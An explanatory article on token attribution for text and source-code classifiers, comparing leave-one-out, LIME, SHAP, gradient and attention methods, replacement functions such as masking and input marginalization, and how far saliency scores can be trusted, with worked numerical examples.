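# Token saliency for text and source-code classifiers: how words are scored, coloured and checked

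## What a token attribution says about a classifier's decision

A token attribution gives each word or symbol in a piece of text or source code a number. The number measures how far that word or symbol pushed a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, towards or away from its decision. Software usually shows these numbers as colours over the text, in what is called a heatmap or saliency map. Developers use these maps to work out why a spam filter blocked a harmless message, or which part of a function set off a vulnerability detector. Two of the standard methods date from 2016 and 2017 and are still in use. *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026) applies both to a classifier of Jira issues, the bugs and tasks that software teams log in the Jira system, so that experts can check whether the words behind a prediction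 relate to software architecture.

### Tokens in, probabilities out

A classifier of this kind first cuts its input into tokens, the units for which it has an entry in a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token. A rare one such as "lackadaisical" may come out as several pieces, or subwords. In code, an identifier like `getUserName` may break into `get`, `User` and `Name`, while brackets and operators often stand alone. The model turns each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding, passes the vectors through its layers and ends with one raw number per class, the logit. A function called softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

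$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

A film-review classifier with two classes might return 0.91 for "positive" and 0.09 for "negative". Code classifiers work the same way. In *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025), the detector takes a whole function as tokens and predicts whether it contains a vulnerability. An explanation method then gives every token a relevance score.

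The attribution method is a second function, applied to the classifier. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a mapping from a text of $n$ tokens to $n$ real numbers, where the tokens may be words, subwords or characters. These numbers can be interpreted only if one knows which output they refer to. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the probability or the logit of the class the model predicted for the original input, and keeps that class fixed even if a changed input would get a different label. The choice between probability and logit affects how large a change appears. With two classes, a fall in probability from 0.98 to 0.95 is only 0.03, but it changes the gap between the logits by about as much as a fall from 0.72 to 0.50.

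### What the sign means

In an invented example, a classifier gives the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.91 probability of being positive. The simplest attribution method, leave-one-out, deletes one word, runs the classifier again and subtracts the new probability from the old one.

| Word removed | Probability of "positive" without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.38 | +0.53 |
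| but | 0.83 | +0.08 |
| acting | 0.90 | +0.01 |
| thin | 0.96 | −0.05 |

A positive score means that the word raised the probability of the class. Without "superb", for example, the classifier would no longer label the review positive. A negative score means that the word lowered that probability, as "thin" did. A score near zero means that removing the word alone barely changes the probability, but the word may still matter in combination with others. In "a superb, wonderful film", either adjective can be enough without the other, so both may score near zero even though together they determine the label.

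Now a snippet of Python, which an imaginary detector rates as vulnerable to SQL injection (an attack that smuggles database commands in through user input) with probability 0.71:

```python
uid = int(request.args["id"])
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = " + str(uid))
```

Suppose that `+` scores +0.31, `execute` +0.22, `users` 0.00 and `int` −0.14. The detector is reacting to a query that the program builds by joining strings. The conversion to an integer counts against the alarm, but not enough to prevent it. The alarm is false, since `int` rejects anything that is not a number. This doesn't make the scores wrong, because they describe how the classifier behaves, including its mistakes, and not whether the code is safe.

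In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from film reviews and listed those with the most negative scores for a recurrent neural network, a type of model that processes text in sequence. In the favourable review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", the word "skip" scored −0.83. This score is the relative change in the model's loss, $-\log P$, rather than a difference between probabilities. $P$ is the probability of the label that human annotators had given. Erasing "skip" removed 83 percent of the loss, which would raise a probability of 0.10 to about 0.68. (The printed formula subtracts the other way round, but the tables and discussion only make sense in this direction.) Such scores cannot fall below −1 but have no upper limit; "masterpiece" reached 104. Li and colleagues scored the correct label, while others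 score the predicted one, so a negative number in their tables marks a word that lowered the probability of the correct label.

### One decision or the whole model

The same tables show why an explanation of one decision is a poor description of the model. The word "best" had an average importance of 4.9 for that network over all the test sentences that contain it, but it scored −0.80 in a negative review that opens "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film". Generalising from that review would suggest that the word harms the classifier, and the average alone does not show that it sometimes does.

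*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) links explanations of single predictions to the decision whether to act on a prediction, and explanations of the whole model to the decision whether to use the model at all. An explanation that holds near one input may not hold elsewhere, and features that matter to the model overall may be irrelevant to a particular case. To help users judge the whole model, the paper proposes selecting a small set of representative inputs and explaining the prediction for each. A token attribution explains the prediction for only one input, so a claim about the whole model requires many attributions.

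### Three families of method

Perturbation methods change the input and record how the output changes. Leave-one-out needs $n+1$ runs of the model for $n$ tokens, one for the original input and one for each deletion (Bastings and Filippova, 2020, *The elephant in the interpretability room*). Other perturbation methods remove many tokens at a time and infer each token's contribution from the resulting changes in the output.

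Gradient methods calculate, without changing the text, how fast the class score $f_c$ would change if a token's embedding $\mathbf{x}_i$ moved slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the network can give this rate for every token. Bastings and Filippova distinguish two quantities. The plain gradient measures sensitivity, which is how strongly the output would react to a change at that position. The gradient multiplied by the embedding, $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f_c \cdot \mathbf{x}_i$, estimates what the token actually at that position contributed. Gradient methods are closely related to perturbation methods, and the documentation of the *Interpreto* software library (2025) describes gradients as the limit of infinitely small perturbations.

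Attention methods score tokens by the attention weights that many networks calculate, which set how much of each token's representation goes into the next step. Researchers dispute whether these weights measure importance. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often had no correlation with gradient scores and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the experiment had separated the weights from the parameters that compute them, so the alternative weights were not tied to anything the model had learned. Bastings and Filippova make an argument that this objection does not address. A weight applies in the middle of the computation, when each representation may already include information from neighbouring tokens, so a high weight at the seventh position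 cannot be read as a high weight on the seventh word.

Only perturbation works on a model that can be reached only through an interface. Commercial interfaces typically accept text and return an answer, and *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that proprietary ones provide neither gradients nor attention weights. Perturbation needs only the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues allow that answer to be a plain yes or no, though a probability gives far more information per query. For models that return free text instead of a class, *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar the output for the perturbed input is to the original output. Perturbation can require many queries. Leave-one-out takes 401 for a function of 400 tokens, and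 more elaborate methods can take thousands.

### From grey squares to source code

The idea came to text from image recognition. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball was still in view the classifier switched to "tennis ball". The part of an image that most strongly activates a layer inside the network can differ from the part that most affects its decision. In a photograph of a car with writing on it, the writing produced the strongest activity in one of the upper layers, but the output depended most on the wheel.

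In February 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which deletes random sets of words and fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs. That December, Li and colleagues published a method that erases single words. They also trained a search procedure to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of signed contributions. Their own method, SHAP, bases its scores on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players.

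Classifiers soon moved to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and researchers adapted the attribution methods to them. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of LIME for a fake-news detector and one of SHAP for the sentiment of tweets, both built on BERT, a widely used transformer for classification. The families of methods have hardly changed since. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (July 2026), still lists perturbation, gradients, local surrogates, Shapley values and attention as the ways to score a token, and adds that researchers have recently adapted them to models that generate text.

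Work on code models took up the idea a few years after work on prose. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), Suneja and colleagues show a C snippet in which shortening the condition `if (b < a)` to `if (b)` changes a vulnerability detector's prediction, although both conditions are true for the snippet's values. In *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Through Program Simplification* (2021), Rabin and colleagues kept removing parts of a program as long as the prediction stayed the same, to find the smallest remnant that still produced it. Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2024) tried saliency methods such as LIME and SHAP with cybersecurity analysts who had to classify source code.

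The grey-square method used on images works less well on language. A photograph with a patch on it is still a photograph, and a pixel can be dimmed by half, but a word such as "not" is either present or absent, which is why Li and colleagues call their method discrete. Gradient methods avoid this problem by making small changes to the embedding, but a point between two embeddings generally corresponds to no word. Deleting a word can leave unnatural text. Without "superb", the example sentence becomes "The plot is thin but the acting is", which few reviewers would write. Bastings and Filippova point out that the probability may then fall because the damaged input no longer resembles the training data, and not because an important word is missing. The damage is easier to see in code, because some of the cut-down programs that Rabin and colleagues generated were syntactically invalid.

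### Faithful, plausible, and no answer key

A set of token scores can be judged on its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, and on its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that many researchers conflated the two.

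Ribeiro and colleagues describe an explanation that looks absurd but is probably right. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 percent of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. But "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier could easily have learned this shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a real reason for it. The explanation's implausibility was useful because it gave the researchers reason to distrust the 94 percent accuracy.

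Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the reverse case by imagining a heatmap tool that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to rely on the classifier when the map looks sensible, and so make better decisions. But the highlighted tokens are unrelated to the ones the classifier used, so better decisions by users are not evidence that a map is faithful. A persuasive but unfaithful map could be dangerous in court, where a judge who believes it shows why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend is worse off than a judge with no map.

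Token scores normally cannot be checked against a right answer, because anyone who could say which tokens the model really used would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human annotations do not solve this problem. If annotators underline the words that make a review positive, they record what people would go by, so a method that correctly reported "Posting" would fail the comparison. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito et al., 2021) explains a prediction by showing a changed version of the code that would have received a different prediction. Its explanations agreed with human ones better than those of an earlier perturbation technique did, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, that is evidence only of plausibility.

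Researchers resort to indirect tests, most often removing the highest-scoring tokens to see whether the prediction gets worse. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the existing measures of faithfulness as not equivalent, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* starts from the fact that they disagree. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to define faithfulness relative to a stated set of changes to the input. The scores must predict the effect of those changes within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for inputs changed in that way. A sentiment classifier trained only on complete sentences would fail the second condition under leave-one-out, even if the scores accurately predicted the effect of removing each word.

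Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever be found, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and the omission will make a difference on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. Researchers have a known answer to check against in one situation, when they plant a shortcut in the training data themselves and confirm that the model has learned it. Even then, they know about the planted token but very little about the other tokens.

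## Taking a word away: deletion, masking and replacement

In every perturbation method, the developer must choose how large a piece of text to remove and what to give the classifier in its place. Either choice can change the scores even when the text and the classifier stay the same, but a finished heatmap rarely shows what was chosen.

### How much to remove

The smallest removable unit is a single token, which may be only part of a word. Deleting one piece of "lackadaisical" leaves a string nobody would write, and the classifier may still react to the remaining pieces. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) lists words and phrases as alternatives to subwords, and *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) adds whole sentences.

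Larger units suit long documents. Harbecke and Alt point out that a classifier of long texts probably reacts very little to the loss of one word. Larger units also save time. The film reviews used in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) average 388 tokens in about 19 sentences. Leave-one-out on such a review would take 389 runs if it removed one token at a time, but only about 20 if it removed one sentence at a time. However, a sentence's score does not show which of its words mattered.

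Mylonas and colleagues score a sentence by averaging its tokens' scores, which can give a very different result from removing the sentence. The average for "a superb, wonderful film" may be close to zero, because when either adjective is removed the classifier can still rely on the other, but deleting the whole sentence might reverse the decision.

Repeated words raise a similar problem. In "The jokes are not funny, but the film is not dull", the first "not" makes a positive rating less likely and the second makes it more likely. Removing them one at a time gives two scores with opposite signs, while removing both gives a single score in which the effects may cancel out. In "a good cast, a good script and a good ending", removing any one "good" has little effect on the classifier's output, and only removing all three shows how much it depends on the word. In a program, where a variable's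 name recurs on many lines, removing one occurrence can also break the code.

Researchers sometimes choose not to perturb part of the input. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses six datasets, four of which pair a document with a query, and it never removes anything from the query. In a reading test of the same kind, *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) removes words from the question and leaves the paragraph intact. Words that are never perturbed have no score, which is different from a score of zero.

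### What goes in the gap

The replacement function determines what takes the removed token's place. The table shows five replacement functions applied to the word "thin" in the invented review from the previous section. The black square stands for a special symbol, and 0 for a vector of zeros.

| Replacement function | What the classifier receives | Grammar | Length and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
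| Deletion | The plot is but the acting is superb | Broken | One word shorter, and every word from "but" on moves up one place |
| Mask or unknown-word symbol | The plot is ■ but the acting is superb | Visible gap, word order intact | Unchanged |
| Zero embedding | The plot is 0 but the acting is superb | Visible gap, word order intact | Unchanged |
| Blocked attention | The plot is (thin) but the acting is superb | Word still there, but cut off from the others | Unchanged |
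| Likely substitutes, averaged | The plot is simple but the acting is superb; The plot is good but the acting is superb; and so on | Usually intact | Unchanged if each substitute is one token |

Blocked attention works only in models that use attention. It sets the removed token's entry in the attention mask to zero, so no other token receives information from it. "Zero" has two meanings in this literature. Hase and colleagues use it for an embedding of zeros, while Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, use it for the token numbered zero in BERT's vocabulary, a padding symbol that normally fills out short inputs.

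Deleting a word also shifts the words after it, which matters because a transformer encodes each token's position. In an example from Mylonas and colleagues, the attention weight from "metric" to "amazing" is 0.07. Deleting the "is" between them raises the weight to 0.12, while replacing it with the unknown-word symbol raises the weight only to 0.08. They recommend the unknown-word symbol for this reason, but one pair of words in one sentence is weak evidence, and the example measures attention weights rather than predictions.

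The mask symbol is more controversial. BERT and its relatives learn language by filling in masked words, so they have at least been trained on the symbol. Mylonas and colleagues object that such a model will infer a fitting word for the gap, which would make the removed word look less important than it is. Kim and colleagues reject the symbol because it never occurs while the classifier is learning its task. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add that even the original language training usually masks only 12 or 15 percent of the tokens, and that later training is likely to erase what the model learned about the symbol. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, average their results over deletion, blocked attention and the mask symbol. Averaging makes the results less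 dependent on any one of the three, but it also hides cases where they give different results.

### When the input no longer looks like text

All of these functions except the last usually produce an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the classifier's training data. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive, but only 0.890 when the padding symbol replaces the second comma. By this measure the comma contributed almost 0.09, although it expresses no opinion. Neural networks tend to give lower probabilities on unfamiliar inputs, an effect Bastings and Filippova warn of.

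Harbecke and Alt imagine an extreme case, a classifier that rates every ungrammatical sentence as negative. It correctly rates "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but deleting almost any word breaks the grammar and reverses the rating, so nearly every word looks important. No word looks important in a negative review, because the rating stays negative whichever word is deleted. The scores would then reflect the classifier's reaction to bad grammar rather than how it recognises praise.

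Feng and colleagues found that the opposite also happens, using a procedure they call input reduction. It removes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the rest and repeats this as long as the model's prediction stays the same. They tracked several candidate reductions at once to find even shorter remnants. They used three models from 2017, which predate BERT. One answered questions about a paragraph and another about a picture. The third decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task known as entailment.

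What remained was often only one or two words. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", yet the reading model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. "What color is the flower?" was reduced to "flower?", and confidence was almost unchanged at 0.82. For each task, the researchers then took 200 examples that the model had got right and gave crowd workers either the full or the reduced version.

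| Task | People's accuracy on full inputs (%) | On reduced inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Questions about a picture | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| Entailment: second sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Entailment: neither | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| Entailment: contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |

The figures for paragraphs measure overlap with the correct answer. The models gave the same answers on the full and reduced versions because the procedure stops before the prediction changes. When workers compared the remaining words with the same number of randomly chosen words, they preferred each about equally often. The evidence that nothing useful remained is weaker for the last two rows of the table, although workers who could not tell may have favoured those labels.

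In one reduction, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the paragraph named one place for the Broncos and another for the Panthers. The first word removed was "Broncos". Nobody could then answer the question, but the model gave the same answer with roughly the same confidence. Leave-one-out would leave "Broncos" uncoloured, and Feng and colleagues do not blame the method for this. Leaving it uncoloured would be accurate, because the model did not need the word, and would expose a fault in the model. But because leave-one-out removes only one word at a time, it misses faults that appear only after several words are gone. The scores were also unstable. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was removed.

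Unfamiliar inputs can therefore distort scores in both directions. The comma got a high score because removing it disturbed the classifier, while words that a person would need got low scores because the models stayed confident without them. No general correction, such as subtracting a fixed amount from every score, would fix both.

### Averaging over likely substitutes

One response is to put another word in the gap. A single substitute would make the score depend on which word it happened to be, so Kim and colleagues average over many of them, a method they call input marginalization. A language model estimates how likely each candidate $\tilde{x}_i$ is at position $i$, given the rest of the text $x_{-i}$. The classifier then gives its probability for class $c$ with that candidate in place, and the average weights each result by the candidate's likelihood:

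$$p(c \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{\tilde{x}_i} p(c \mid \tilde{x}_i, x_{-i}) \, p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{-i})$$

Suppose a method replaces "superb" in the invented review, which the classifier rates positive with probability 0.91. The language model offers "good" with likelihood 0.5, "fine" and "awful" with 0.2 each, and "wooden" with 0.1. The classifier rates the four resulting versions positive with probabilities 0.89, 0.80, 0.12 and 0.10. The weighted average is 0.64, so "superb" scores +0.27, compared with +0.53 under deletion.

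In the example with the comma, "not" would cut the probability to 0.457, but its likelihood there is only 0.002, so it hardly affects the average. Most candidates are too unlikely to matter. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, and Kim and colleagues skipped every candidate with a likelihood of 0.00001 or less. That left an average of 791 candidates per position, and the scores correlated at 0.9999 with those from the full calculation. Even so, a sentence of 20 tokens needs nearly 16,000 runs of the classifier, compared with 21 for leave-one-out. Raising the threshold to 0.001 left only 33 candidates per position and lowered the correlation to 0.993. Scoring the joint effect of two words takes far more computation, because the average then covers pairs of candidates.

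Harbecke and Alt published much the same idea a few months earlier, but they drew 100 substitutes for each word from BERT instead of adding up all likely candidates. One of their sentences was "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a classifier correctly rated as negative. Deleting "forced" changes the rating little, because the remaining words are still negative. But the substitutes included "beautiful", "sweet" and "wonderful", each of which made the classifier rate the sentence as clearly positive. "Forced" therefore scored high under their method and low under deletion. Both scores are correct, because deletion measures the effect of removing the word and their method measures the effect of replacing it.

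Differences of this kind were common. Harbecke and Alt's scores had a correlation with deletion scores of 0.60 on entailment, 0.52 on film reviews and only 0.25 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low figure for grammar makes sense, since deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, which is the fault the classifier is supposed to detect.

Averaging also changes what a low score means. In "a complete waste of time", a language model can predict "waste" almost with certainty. Nearly all the weight in the average then falls on the original word, so "waste" scores close to zero even if the classifier relies on it heavily. The method measures how much a word adds beyond what the context already implies. This is reasonable to measure, but a reader who sees no colour on "waste" will probably conclude that the classifier ignored it.

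The scores also depend on the language model. When ordinary BERT supplied the substitutes, Kim and colleagues got high scores for "film" and "movie" in film reviews. After they trained BERT further on the reviews, the score of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321, although the classifier was the same. They consider the later scores more reasonable, but this is a judgement of plausibility and does not show that the scores are more faithful. In a separate test, they replaced high-scoring words with samples from BERT and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. On a measure where lower is better, input marginalization scored 0.497, against 0.517 for the unknown-word symbol and 0.528 for padding. The lead is small, and the test favoured their method because its replacements came from the same kind of language model.

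### A correct measurement that readers misunderstand

Hase and colleagues find the usual objection to damaged inputs too weak. The objection is that such inputs leave the cause of a change in the output unclear. For a given trained model, the cause is clear, because someone replaced a token and the output changed. A model for which the damaged input was normal would have been trained on different data, and so would be a different model.

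Hase and colleagues argue that people take a token score to show what the classifier learned to treat as evidence during training. But the classifier has learned nothing about inputs unlike its training data, so its output on them depends largely on other factors, such as the tendencies the model had before it was trained on the task and the random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. They call scores computed from such inputs socially misaligned, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

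One published example of masking uses a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain how the classifier scored a word, the method replaces the word with the mask symbol, which is then the only thing in the input. Every explanation therefore subtracts the classifier's output for a lone mask symbol, and no training example taught the classifier what that output should be. Suppose it is 0.2 after one training run and 0.7 after another. A neutral word such as "table", with a probability of 0.5 for "positive" in both runs, scores +0.3 in the first and −0.2 in the second. A heatmap would show "table" in opposite colours, even though the two classifiers agree about every word in the dictionary.

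In this example the chance element shifts all scores by the same amount, so the ranking of words stays the same. In longer texts the ranking can change, because each removal produces a different unfamiliar input and the error can vary from word to word.

### Five replacement functions compared

Hase and colleagues also measured how much each replacement function disturbs a classifier. They trained BERT and its successor RoBERTa on SNLI, a collection of entailment problems, and SST-2, a set of short film-review texts rated positive or negative, with ten random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random and compared the classifiers' accuracy under each function. Every function had to replace the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from how they were replaced.

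Blocked attention and the mask symbol did the least damage, despite the theoretical objections to the mask symbol. The better of the two beat the third-best function by up to 1.6 percentage points with BERT and 5.5 with RoBERTa on SNLI, and by up to 2.4 and 4.7 points on SST-2. Zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask symbol for BERT on SST-2, and averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best function. For models without special training, the paper recommends blocked attention or the mask symbol.

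The poor result for substitutes is good evidence against using them when many words are missing, but much weaker evidence against using them for one word at a time. Accuracy is only a stand-in for how unfamiliar the input is. If a language model replaces "superb" with "awful", the new sentence looks normal, but a classifier that reads it correctly is marked wrong against the original label. Removing half or more of the tokens also leaves the language model little context for choosing substitutes. Kim and colleagues stopped their own test at 20 percent because they expected BERT's guesses to get worse beyond that.

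### Training on texts with missing words

A more radical solution is to train the classifier on damaged inputs as well. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of its tokens. A classifier cannot reliably get the label right from so little text. The best it can do is learn how likely each label is given the remaining words, which makes its output on an incomplete text meaningful.

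The extra training lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. In a further test with BERT on SNLI, it improved accuracy on inputs with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement functions almost disappeared. The researchers left out averaging over substitutes because it is too slow to use in training. They claim that what the model learned from data now plays a larger part, but not that the influence of the random seed is gone.

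But by their own argument, the retrained classifier is a different model. Its scores describe the old one only if both use the same words for the same reasons, and similar accuracy does not establish that. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites earlier work in which models with indistinguishable accuracy had contradictory attributions for the same input. In the tests by Hase and colleagues, removing the words that a search had selected as important usually lowered the retrained models' confidence less than the originals'. A company that trains its spam filter this way before release can explain the filter it uses, but a retrained copy of last year's filter may give the wrong explanation for why the original blocked a message.

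Madsen and colleagues base their method on this, training one model both to do the task and to support explanations. Half of the examples in each training batch stay complete. For the other half, the procedure draws a masking rate between 0 and 100 percent and masks that share of the tokens. The wider range matters for leave-one-out because the damaged copies that Hase and colleagues used had always lost at least half of their tokens, so their models never trained on a text with just one word missing.

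A classifier trained with random masking may still mishandle the masks that an explanation produces, since an explanation may remove all the adjectives and leave the rest. Madsen and colleagues therefore add a statistical test. It records the typical values inside the network for randomly masked examples, then checks whether the values for an explanation's masked inputs fit the same pattern. The test can detect a mismatch but cannot prove that there is none. With RoBERTa on 16 datasets, they found that methods that mask tokens were generally more faithful than gradient methods. However, they also measured faithfulness by masking tokens, which gives those methods an advantage.

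In 2026, Guide Labs extended the idea from the final stage of training to all of it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that learns by restoring text in which anywhere from none to all of the tokens are masked. It scores an input token by leave-one-out, replacing the token with the mask symbol and measuring the change in the logit. Guide Labs reports that the model comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These results reflect the model's other interpretability features as well as the masking. They suggest that the approach is practical at this size, but it doesn't help with a model that someone else has already trained.

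### Noise in place of removal

Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, leave the model as it is and disturb the input less. Their method adds random noise to one token's embedding and searches for the largest amount that leaves the model's prediction unchanged. It repeats the search for every token and takes the smallest of the results, $k_{\min}$, which is the limit for the most sensitive token. It then adds noise $\mathbf{n}$ of that strength to each token in turn and records how far the probability of the original output falls:

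$$s_i = p(X) - p(X \text{ with } k_{\min}\mathbf{n} \text{ added to token } i)$$

Every token thus gets the same amount of noise, and none gets enough to change the prediction. The researchers tested the method on six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, which are closer to current practice than the classifiers in the older experiments. The task was to continue a text, for instance by naming the sport that LeBron James plays. On their measure of faithfulness, where random scores get zero, Noiser averaged 1.81 on such factual sentences. The best of the nine other methods reached 0.59, and occlusion, which blanks out parts of the input, reached 0.46. The measure randomly blanks parts of the embeddings, which is more like adding noise than removing words.

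A second test measured how well each method picked out the words that carry the answer. A larger language model received only the half of the words that the method had scored highest and had to produce the original answer. It succeeded in 51 percent of cases with the words from occlusion, the older method, and in 45 percent with those from Noiser.

Noiser's safeguard is also limited, because a prediction can stay the same even when the input is unlike the training data. The reading model, for example, gave the same answer to "did" as to the whole question. Noiser's score measures how sensitive the model is to a small disturbance at one position, which may be quite different from the effect of removing the word. Noiser also needs access to the embeddings, so it does not work through a text-only interface.

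## Turning the model's reactions into scores

Whatever stands in for a removed word, the classifier returns only a probability for each altered text. An attribution method has to turn these probabilities into one number per word. The main methods do this so differently that the same word can count as evidence for a class under one method and against it under another, and a two-word review is enough to show why. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities of "positive" to "not bad" and to everything that deletion can leave of it:

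| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 |
| not | 0.4 |
| bad | 0.1 |
| not bad | 0.7 |

Either word alone makes the text look more negative than no text at all, but together they make it positive.

### Leave-one-out

Write $f(S)$ for the classifier's output when only the words in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ for the full set of $n$ words. Leave-one-out gives word $i$ the score

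$$s_i = f(N) - f(N \setminus \{i\})$$

"Not" scores 0.7 − 0.1 = +0.6 and "bad" scores 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3, so a heatmap would colour both as evidence for "positive". The calculation takes only three runs of the classifier and gives the same scores each time.

These scores are useful to an editor because they show how the prediction for this text changes if one word is removed. Without "bad", the probability drops to 0.4. But the scores are not shares of the prediction, since they add up to 0.9, while the probability for the whole review is only 0.2 higher than for the empty text. Leave-one-out never runs the model on the empty text, and in a longer review it would never run the model on a text with two words missing.

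### LIME: a linear rule for many damaged copies

In LIME, the scores are the numbers in the linear formula that it fits to the classifier's outputs. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the software's default procedure:

1. List the $d$ distinct words in the text.
2. Pick a random number $s$ between 1 and $d$, and delete $s$ randomly chosen words wherever they occur.
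3. Run the classifier on what is left, and repeat until there are 5,000 copies.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the more words it has kept.
5. Fit a linear formula to the classifier's outputs, with the heavier copies counting for more.

The weight depends only on the share of distinct words that a copy has lost:

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

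The kernel width $\nu$ sets how quickly the weight falls. Its default is 0.25, which the LIME package's documentation lists as 25 because the software multiplies distances by 100. With this default, a copy missing a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing nine tenths gets 0.02. The average copy is missing about half of its words, so the "local" in LIME's name includes texts far from the original.

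The formula in step 5 is a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the classifier on these copies:

$$g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_d z_d$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if the copy still contains word $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the word's score. LIME chooses the values that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors plus a mild penalty on large scores (ridge regression). By default it reports at most ten words because, Ribeiro and colleagues argue, nobody can make sense of hundreds of scores. LIME runs the classifier 5,000 times however long the text is. In 2016 this took less than three seconds on a laptop for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, but a large transformer is far slower.

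If all four versions of "not bad" count equally, the best linear formula starts at 0.325, adds 0.25 for "not" and subtracts 0.05 for "bad". It is wrong by 0.175 on every version, because each word alone lowers the probability but the two together raise it, and no linear formula can reproduce that. A formula fitted without the empty text can match the other three versions exactly. It starts at −0.2 and adds the leave-one-out scores, 0.6 for "not" and 0.3 for "bad". However, it gives the empty text an impossible probability of −0.2, while the classifier gives it 0.5.

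LIME's default settings produce neither of these fits. Every random copy loses at least one word, so the original would appear only once among the 5,000 copies, as the software's first entry. About 1,250 copies would read "not", another 1,250 "bad", and 2,500 would be empty. The empty copies have such low weights that together they count for slightly less than the one original. Calculated by hand, the score for "not" is between +0.2 and +0.3, and the score for "bad" is slightly below zero. The exact figures depend on the ridge penalty, though it hardly matters for a text of a few dozen words.

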